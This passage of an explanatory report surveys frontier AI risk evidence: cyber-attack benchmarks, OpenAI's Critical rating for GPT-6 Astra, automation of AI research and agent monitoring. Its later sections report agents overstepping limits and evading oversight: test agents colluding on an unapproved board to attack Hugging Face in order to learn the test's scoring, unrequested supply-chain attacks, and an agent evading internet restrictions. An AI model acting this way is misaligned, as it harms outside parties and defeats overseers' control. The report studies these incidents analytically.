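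The finding for Opus 5.5 thus depends partly on how well Anthropic had assessed Mythos 5.1. For that model, experts rated the help they received on a scale from 0 to 4, where 3 is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist and 4 to consulting a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the three chemists gave the model a 3, and the third gave it a 0. No expert has yet given any model a 4, which supports Anthropic's conclusion. But with so few raters, one person's opinion or skill with the model can change the overall result.

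*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique based on the public evidence, agrees that the model is unlikely to have reached CB-2. It criticizes the finding for relying on subjective ratings from possibly fewer than ten experts. It also suggests that the RNA test understated the model's ability, because the human participants had an estimated two to ten times the resources allowed to the model.

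The critique's most serious complaint is that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological risks, although it had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to assess other risks, such as autonomy. Much of the evidence is too dangerous to publish, so readers cannot check the experts' ratings. The critique proposes giving an outside assessor all the non-public data and letting the assessor publish its conclusions, as SecureBio did for a recent Anthropic risk report.

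## Cyber attacks

Cyber security is the first field in which OpenAI has rated a model Critical, its highest risk level. In 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of the apprentice-level tasks set by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models. By 2025 they completed about half, and one had completed an expert-level task for the first time, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level tasks 73% of the time. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyber attacks that September.

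One reason for this speed is that a program can check whether an attack has worked. In a "capture-the-flag" task, the organisers hide a random string in a computer system where only someone who breaks in can read it. A model that submits the right string has succeeded, so the same check can supply a reward in training and a score in a test. Models can also practise many times, because a simulated network is software that researchers can reset after each failed attempt.

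The work is also entirely digital, so a model that writes a working attack program can usually run it too, whereas a good plan for growing a virus still needs someone with laboratory skills to carry it out. A test of cyber attack skills can therefore come much closer to the real harm than a virology exam can. It is less clear how much of the progress comes from training on security tasks, since general programming skill also helps.

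### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that it would take people 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that the steps form nine milestones and that a model can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

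Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts and completing an average of 22 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model finished in 6 of 10. If both versions were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The later version also finished "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. This is better evidence of improvement, because no model had finished it before.

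Small gains in reliability could produce such a jump. By the compounding formula for long projects, a model would need to succeed at each of the 32 steps about 96.3% of the time to finish 30% of its attempts, and about 98.4% of the time to finish 60%. In practice, one obstacle can stop a model repeatedly. The first version of Mythos Preview failed at Cooling Tower because it got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so AISI could not tell how well it would have handled the industrial equipment.

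Both simulations are easier than an attack on a well-run company because the model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending the network, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once inside, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

### A better-protected network

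AISI later built a harder simulation, "Zero Energy", with help from a security company and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The network has modern access controls and automatic protection on its computers, and its designers did not plant a route through it. The model receives only the goal of taking control of the research part of the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At the lower price, $10,000 would pay for about 60 runs, so cost would deter few attackers.

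This result partly answers the objection about undefended networks. But nobody was watching for intruders, AISI had turned off one important protection for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. The network was also small and, unlike most companies' networks, used no cloud services. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. He also thought the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

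AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. A skilled attacker might guide the models past obstacles that stop them when they work alone.

### How quickly cyber tasks are getting longer

AISI also uses a separate set of shorter cyber tasks to estimate 80% time horizons, much as METR does for software. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, a 2.8-fold increase per year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold per year. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than expected from either trend, but AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

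The task lengths are less certain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable. Without that limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

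### From known flaws to working attacks

Two public benchmarks test the narrower skill of writing an exploit, which is software that uses a flaw in a program to take control of it. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a description and the code that fixed it. Automatic checks then test for 16 abilities, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own program. In May 2026, the eight publicly available models tested could often make V8 crash but almost never take control of it. Mythos Preview, which was not public, used 18 of the 41 flaws to run its own program.

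*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 tasks drawn from ordinary programs, the V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux operating system. To succeed, a model must obtain a secret string that only an intruder could read, and a second AI agent checks that the model used the intended flaw rather than an easier one. With two hours per task, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks (17%) and GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13%). Standard defences substantially reduced success but did not prevent it.

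OpenAI tested Astra on both benchmarks, without the safeguards of the public version, and on two sets of tasks that the model was unlikely to have seen:

| Test | What counts | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Abilities shown for each known flaw over five attempts | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitGym | Taking control through the intended flaw | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | Taking control through a recent flaw | 39.0% | 5.5% or 11.5% |
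| SRE-Bench | Working out what a program does without its source code | 88.0% | 55.9% |

The ExploitGym scores are not directly comparable with those from May, because OpenAI used a slightly smaller version with 869 tasks and set no time limit.

Sol's two scores on recent flaws come from different limits on its work. The benchmark stops a model after 300 turns, and Sol often needed more. OpenAI's table lists its score under that limit as 5.5%, but a footnote gives 11.5% at similar settings when Sol hit fewer limits. Astra's score is about seven times the first figure and about 3.4 times the second. The test has only 20 flaws, so Astra's score has a standard error of up to 11 points.

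Leaked material clearly helped on the original ExploitBench. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a task in which Astra could not exploit the flaw it was given, so it took control through a different published flaw that it recalled. ExploitBench gave it full credit, whereas the second agent in ExploitGym should reject such an attempt. Astra's perfect score therefore partly reflects its knowledge of old flaws.

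The drop from 100% to 39.0% still overstates the effect of leaked material. Some of the new flaws may be impossible to exploit, and the two tests also differ in scoring and targets. The original test gives partial credit, so a model that showed 8 of the 16 abilities for every flaw would score 50% without completing an attack. The newer test counts only attacks that take control, and it includes complete releases of Chrome as well as V8. Memory also cannot explain all of Astra's ability, because it discovered and used two unreported flaws during the newer test, and its large lead on SRE-Bench came from programs that the benchmark's designers had written privately.

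The 39% success rate on recent flaws is more useful for judging risk than the 100% rate on old ones, because many organisations have already repaired the old flaws. An attacker who can exploit about two in five recent flaws has many ways to attack.

### OpenAI's route from High to Critical

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyber attacks in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. In August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and then paused internal work with the model where that work did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the model met the Critical threshold.

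A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Neither condition refers to human experts, so OpenAI can classify a model by what it does to real software, without first showing that the model outperforms security professionals or makes other people more capable.

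Its main evidence came from two trials on real products. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, up to 64 helper agents and standard tools, and supervised it without offering ideas. In the first trial, Astra broke out of a widely used browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the copy being tested lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. In the second, it took full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

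In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular, which tested Astra for OpenAI, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for Sol. According to OpenAI, some of Astra's successes involved previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

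The first condition refers to "many" systems, but the evidence covers only one browser and one operating system, so the case for it depends on how far OpenAI can generalise from them. AISI's later test with Zero Energy, although a simulation, supports the second condition because the models had only a goal and found their own way through a protected network. The Critical classification looks reasonable on the combined evidence, but OpenAI made it before the AISI result was available.

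The public version of Astra can review code for weaknesses and help repair them. It refuses more advanced requests, such as writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is dangerous. Security professionals who pass OpenAI's checks can apply for a less restricted version called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for such exploits with the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. In a test of more advanced cyber work, Daybreak Blue users got full help with only 3.5% of requests.

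These limits depend on the safeguards working. Astra refused 91.5% of prompts designed to trick it into helping with cyber attacks, compared with 59% for Sol. Someone who made ten independent attempts would get past Astra's own refusals at least once about 59% of the time, so OpenAI also relies on monitoring and bans. Four outside companies tested the complete system and found no trick that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure.

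### Attackers, defenders and the time to patch

Defenders can use the same skills as attackers. Anyone who finds a flaw can report it or exploit it, and once the maker has released a patch and users have installed it, attackers can no longer use the flaw. Defenders also have the advantage that they can examine their own source code, test their systems before release and legally use the most capable models. After its trials, OpenAI had Astra write reports and patches for the flaws the model had found. When AISI had several leading models look for weaknesses in a test copy of its own systems, every model found some worth fixing.

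The usual reply is that defenders need more time. A company has to test a patch to make sure it doesn't break anything, and then each user has to install it. Meanwhile, the patch can show attackers where the flaw was. ExploitBench tests this situation by giving the model the code that fixed each flaw.

A simple calculation shows how much this timing matters. Suppose that half the remaining vulnerable organisations install a patch every m days. After t days, the share still exposed is

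0.5^(t/m)

Let m be the number of days it takes half of the organisations that are still unpatched to install a patch. If m is 10 and attackers need 30 days to write an exploit, 12.5% of organisations are still exposed when the attacks begin. If a model cuts the attackers' time to one day, 93% are still exposed. To bring the share back to 12.5%, m would have to fall to eight hours. The numbers are invented, but they show why the NCSC now advises organisations to deal with flaws "within hours, not days". It also recommends disconnecting systems that nobody can patch, which may be impossible for a hospital that depends on an old scanner.

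Restricting the best models gives defenders only a short head start. Anyone can download open-weight models and run them without safeguards. The most capable ones are four to seven months behind the leading closed models on AISI's cyber tests, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI considers the seven-month figure less certain because it comes from only a few simulated networks. If the same gap applied to Astra, attackers could have a comparable open model between January and April 2027.

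Defenders probably gain as much as attackers from using reasoning models to find software flaws, but less from using them to write exploits faster. A software company that can update its customers' programs automatically may end up safer, while an organisation with old equipment and a small technical staff is more likely to be worse off.

### Attacks on real organisations

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers deceived the model about the purpose of the work and broke into a small number of the targets. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions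 in each operation.

That share measures how much labour the attackers saved, not how much more they could do. A state-sponsored group might have carried out the same attacks with more staff. The model also made mistakes that people had to catch, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work or presenting public information as secret. Most of what outsiders know about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which did not name the victims.

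AI that saves attackers labour can increase the total harm, because a group that needs fewer people per target can attack more targets. Criminals also benefit in this way. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them.

Both cases involved much weaker models than Astra. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in the month it detected the espionage campaign, had a 16-minute horizon on AISI's tasks. The attackers could use such a model because they made the main decisions themselves and gave it shorter tasks.

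Developers can report only the misuse they detect on their own systems. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no record with any developer, so the disclosed cases are a minimum for total misuse.

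## Automated AI research and agents acting without authorization

Most capability thresholds concern one kind of harm, such as a biological weapon or a cyber attack. Developers have a separate threshold for AI research because a model that speeds up the development of its successors could make every other dangerous capability arrive sooner.

If automation speeds up AI research, dangerous abilities could arrive before the safeguards against them are ready. Suppose a dangerous ability is two years away at the current pace and the safeguards will take 18 months to build, which leaves six months to spare. If AI research becomes twice as fast and the safeguards still take 18 months, the ability will arrive after one year, six months before the safeguards. Safety research might speed up too, but *Measuring AI R&D Automation* argues that nobody yet knows whether it would keep pace. The essay also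 warns that AI systems involved in the research could sabotage experiments meant to make models safer.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic devoted about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development (R&D) to safety in a sample week in July 2026. The share was about 12% for the R&D that AI itself was driving.

### Agents against researchers

RE-Bench, an early benchmark of this ability, consists of seven machine learning engineering problems. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains that RE-Bench's designers built it to compare agents with human experts under time limits. A short limit favours the agent, which can try dozens of small changes while a person is still reading the code. With more time, a person who has understood the problem may keep finding improvements after the agent has stopped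 making progress. Because the limit can decide which side does better, a claim that agents beat experts at AI research needs to state how many hours each side had.

Agents now outperform people in some comparisons that give people much more time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) summarises results from developers' recent system cards, finding that models generally do better than people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation tasks but often fail at complex debugging.

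Anthropic repeats one such comparison with every model it releases. The model has to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible, and the code must still pass the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading the result as a speedup of real training, because the result depends on how much the starting code can be improved. Code that already runs at half its maximum speed, for example, can become at most twice as fast.

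Anthropic also gave agents the less narrowly defined problem of finding ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. That is roughly ten times the hours two people work in a week, although the agents worked in parallel. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring rule. The resulting method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

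### Two unpublished papers

Research often has no score to improve, so researchers have to decide what evidence would answer the question and recognise when an approach has failed. To test whether an AI agent could do this, Kirgis and colleagues used two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received each paper's research question, six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and access to processors for experiments. It could search the web but could not find the answer there. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

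They rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and the only technical problem they could not solve was a bug in the harness. Their judgement was much worse than their engineering. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, then presented the negative results as findings. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats instead of changing direction. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

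The agents' own automated reviewer never accepted a draft. If such a reviewer could reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use its verdicts as a reward in training, as they use answer keys and software tests. But both papers were poor, and a program that rejected everything would have done just as well, so the experiment cannot show whether the reviewer could tell the difference.

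Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already chosen their own approach to the question. A repeat of one test with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures. The research team includes Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change the economy slowly, but the results did not simply confirm the team's beliefs. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. Newer models might also show better judgement.

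Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much of the leading AI companies' progress requires open-ended research, the kind the agents failed at, and how much comes from improving a known score. Anthropic argues that major new ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Agents are already good at this work.

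Anthropic also has some evidence that models' judgement is improving. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked several models to suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The rise between models suggests that their judgement is improving, but the 64% does not show that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff, because it comes only from moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

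### How much research the companies delegate

In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of how much of the company's AI R&D Claude performs. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and it collaborated or led in more than 90%. None of the measured work had reached AL5.

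Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings, which are based on internal records such as Slack messages. A model may misjudge how much a person contributed, especially if the person made important decisions in a conversation that left no record. The increase since February is too large to be only measurement error, but the exact percentage depends on how the models divide work into tasks and how they distinguish collaborating from leading.

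In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that people can direct to complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a member of its research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. A day an agent spends on a failed experiment adds as much to the total as a day spent on a successful one.

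People still contribute a great deal to the agents' successes. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours required at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than ever before, but the company also had more computing power, so agents cannot account for the whole increase.

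None of these measures shows how much faster the companies' models are improving. In March, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. The company believes the true figure was lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's February risk report, notes that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. It also objects that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI research is fully automated.

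By August, Anthropic believed AI had significantly sped up its research but did not believe AI had doubled its pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic later declared that it had met its threshold for automated research, but it based that judgement on models it expected to build, so the declaration does not show that the pace had already doubled.

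### Why faster tasks may not double the pace

A company can delegate a quarter of its research to AI and still be far from doubling its research speed. The unchanged part of the work limits the overall gain, as it did with software releases, which rose much less than coding activity. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The real gain from delegating that 26% must be smaller, because someone still has to write the instructions and supervise. If making training code faster took up 5% of researchers' time, a model that did it 52 times as fast would raise their overall speed by only about 5%.

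The factor of 1.35 is not an upper limit on AI's contribution, since the rest of the work has not stayed the same. Claude also collaborates on roughly 64% of it. If the led work took no time, the collaborative work became 1.6 times as fast and the last 10% did not change, the pace would double:

1 / (0.10 + 0.64/1.6) = 2

These calculations treat shares of work as shares of time, which may be inaccurate. Still, they suggest that Anthropic's progress towards a doubling depends as much on how quickly people work with Claude as on how many tasks they hand over to it completely.

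When one part of a process speeds up, another part becomes the bottleneck. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and human code review has become a constraint. Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks disappear. If testing a new training method takes three weeks on the available chips, an agent that writes the code in a minute instead of a week shortens the experiment from four weeks to three.

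### Whether faster research would sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask what would happen if a company stopped hiring researchers and buying chips. Better models could still improve its training methods, which would in turn produce better models. If this loop is strong enough, progress keeps getting faster without any other input, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. If it is weak, progress slows down. Automating all AI research would not guarantee acceleration, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last.

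Their condition multiplies the strength of three links:

(return to research) × (effect of better models on research) × (effect of better methods on models) > 1

Each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. To estimate the first, Cunningham and colleagues compare the rate of improvement in training methods with the growth rate of research effort. They assume both have tripled each year, which gives an elasticity of 1. They estimate the third at 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many benchmarks. The middle link therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher on the index must make AI research about 15% more productive.

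Their rough estimate of the actual gain since the arrival of coding agents is 9%. The product of the three links is then about 0.59, so progress would not accelerate by itself. The loop would still amplify other improvements. A 1% improvement in methods would lead to another 0.59%, then another 0.35%, and so on, with the total approaching 1/(1 − 0.59), or about 2.4%.

The conclusion depends heavily on how fast training methods are improving, and Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates. The table repeats their calculation with some of these, keeping the other values the same:

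| Yearly improvement in training methods | Productivity gain needed per index point | Does 9% suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% | No |
| 3-fold (their main estimate) | 15% | No |
| 3.5-fold | 13% | No |
| 10-fold | 7% | Yes |

The two lower estimates cover only pre-training, and the two higher ones cover all of training. With the highest estimate, the loop would already be strong enough. But research effort may also be growing faster than threefold, since OpenAI reported that coding agents' share of its research computing power had risen 100-fold in six months. If the company needs much more effort for the same progress, the return to research is lower and the required gain is higher. Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration very rough. They also find that the effect of better models on research has recently been increasing.

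Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be brief. Suppose training requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing that one's use to almost nothing would nearly halve the total, but further improvements would then achieve very little until someone found a way to improve the other. Progress might also remain concentrated in work that a program can check, such as optimising code, without making models much better at running a company or treating patients. But companies keep buying chips. If better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more computing power, this second loop could keep progress accelerating when the first alone would not.

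Faster research can therefore outpace safeguards even if the feedback never becomes self-sustaining. Safeguards would be late whether the extra speed came from AI alone or from AI together with more people and chips.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Tests of research skill, like most tests that companies use to make risk decisions, measure capability, or what a model can do when asked. Autonomy risk also depends on propensity, or what a model tends to do without being asked. An accountant with access to a client's bank account may know how to empty it, but an exam in banking procedures would not show whether the accountant would steal the money.

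Researchers measure propensity by giving a model an ordinary goal and watching how it pursues that goal. They need many runs, because behaviour that occurs in one task out of 10,000 will probably not appear in a test of 100 tasks, but would occur about 100 times a month at a company that runs a million tasks a month. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August, so rare behaviour matters much more there than in a conversation with a single chatbot.

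In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. But METR, which investigated the attack, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board that nobody had approved, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the main purpose of the attack seemed to be to learn how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

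A score on a hacking test shows whether an agent can break into an assigned target. It could not have revealed that agents would choose a target outside the test, or that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents would cooperate. The attack partly resembles the cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol's programming tests, where the model looked for hidden information about how to pass, but here the search harmed a company unconnected to the test. OpenAI's incident report shows that supervision also failed, because the company did not trace the attack to its agents until 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

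The UK AI Security Institute studied similar behaviour in a simulation. TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs, an early version of Astra without OpenAI's cyber filters carried out an attack that nobody had requested. The attack reached targets outside the assigned task through software those targets relied on. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs.

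These percentages combine propensity with capability, because they count only completed attacks. If both models had attempted the attack in 40% of runs, the percentages would mean that Astra succeeded in 73% of its attempts and Sol in about 16%. Astra might then be no more inclined than Sol to exceed its instructions, but more capable of doing so. The distinction affects what the developer should do, because training might reduce the number of attempts, whereas tighter access controls would make each attempt less likely to succeed. Astra's written reasoning has also become harder to read, so it helps supervisors less.

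Anadolu Agency reported in July that three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, had also breached three real organisations during tests that Anthropic or its partners had set up incorrectly. An agent can reach a real network through such a mistake while following its instructions, so these cases may be better evidence of the precautions around the tests than of the models' propensities.

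### Pauses and monitoring

When OpenAI discovered its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack, it shut down a service it used for training and later restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its training environments and monitoring. Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

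OpenAI's changes did not solve the problem. Press Trust of India reported in September that an agent in a training run had evaded restrictions on internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and announced a broader pause in training, testing and using its most capable models with tools. Later that month, Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A test of propensity rather than capability apparently prevented the release. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about a month after the planned date for the shelved model. Judging whether that was long enough requires the new model's results on the tests its predecessor failed.

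Companies also use AI to monitor their agents, because there are too many records for people to read. Mint reports that an automatic monitor checks every action on Anthropic's most-used agent platform before the agent can carry it out. In August the monitor examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000. A second system flags about 100,000 records a week for further automatic review, and people see about 50 of them. These figures don't measure how many of the blocked actions were harmful or how many harmful ones the monitors missed.

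Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to make safety rules mandatory. Restricting one model may not slow a company's research much. According to OpenAI's records, it moved Astra to more secure research environments on 7 August, and the computing power used for Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59.2% over the following week. The amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline, which implies that the total fell by only about 2%.
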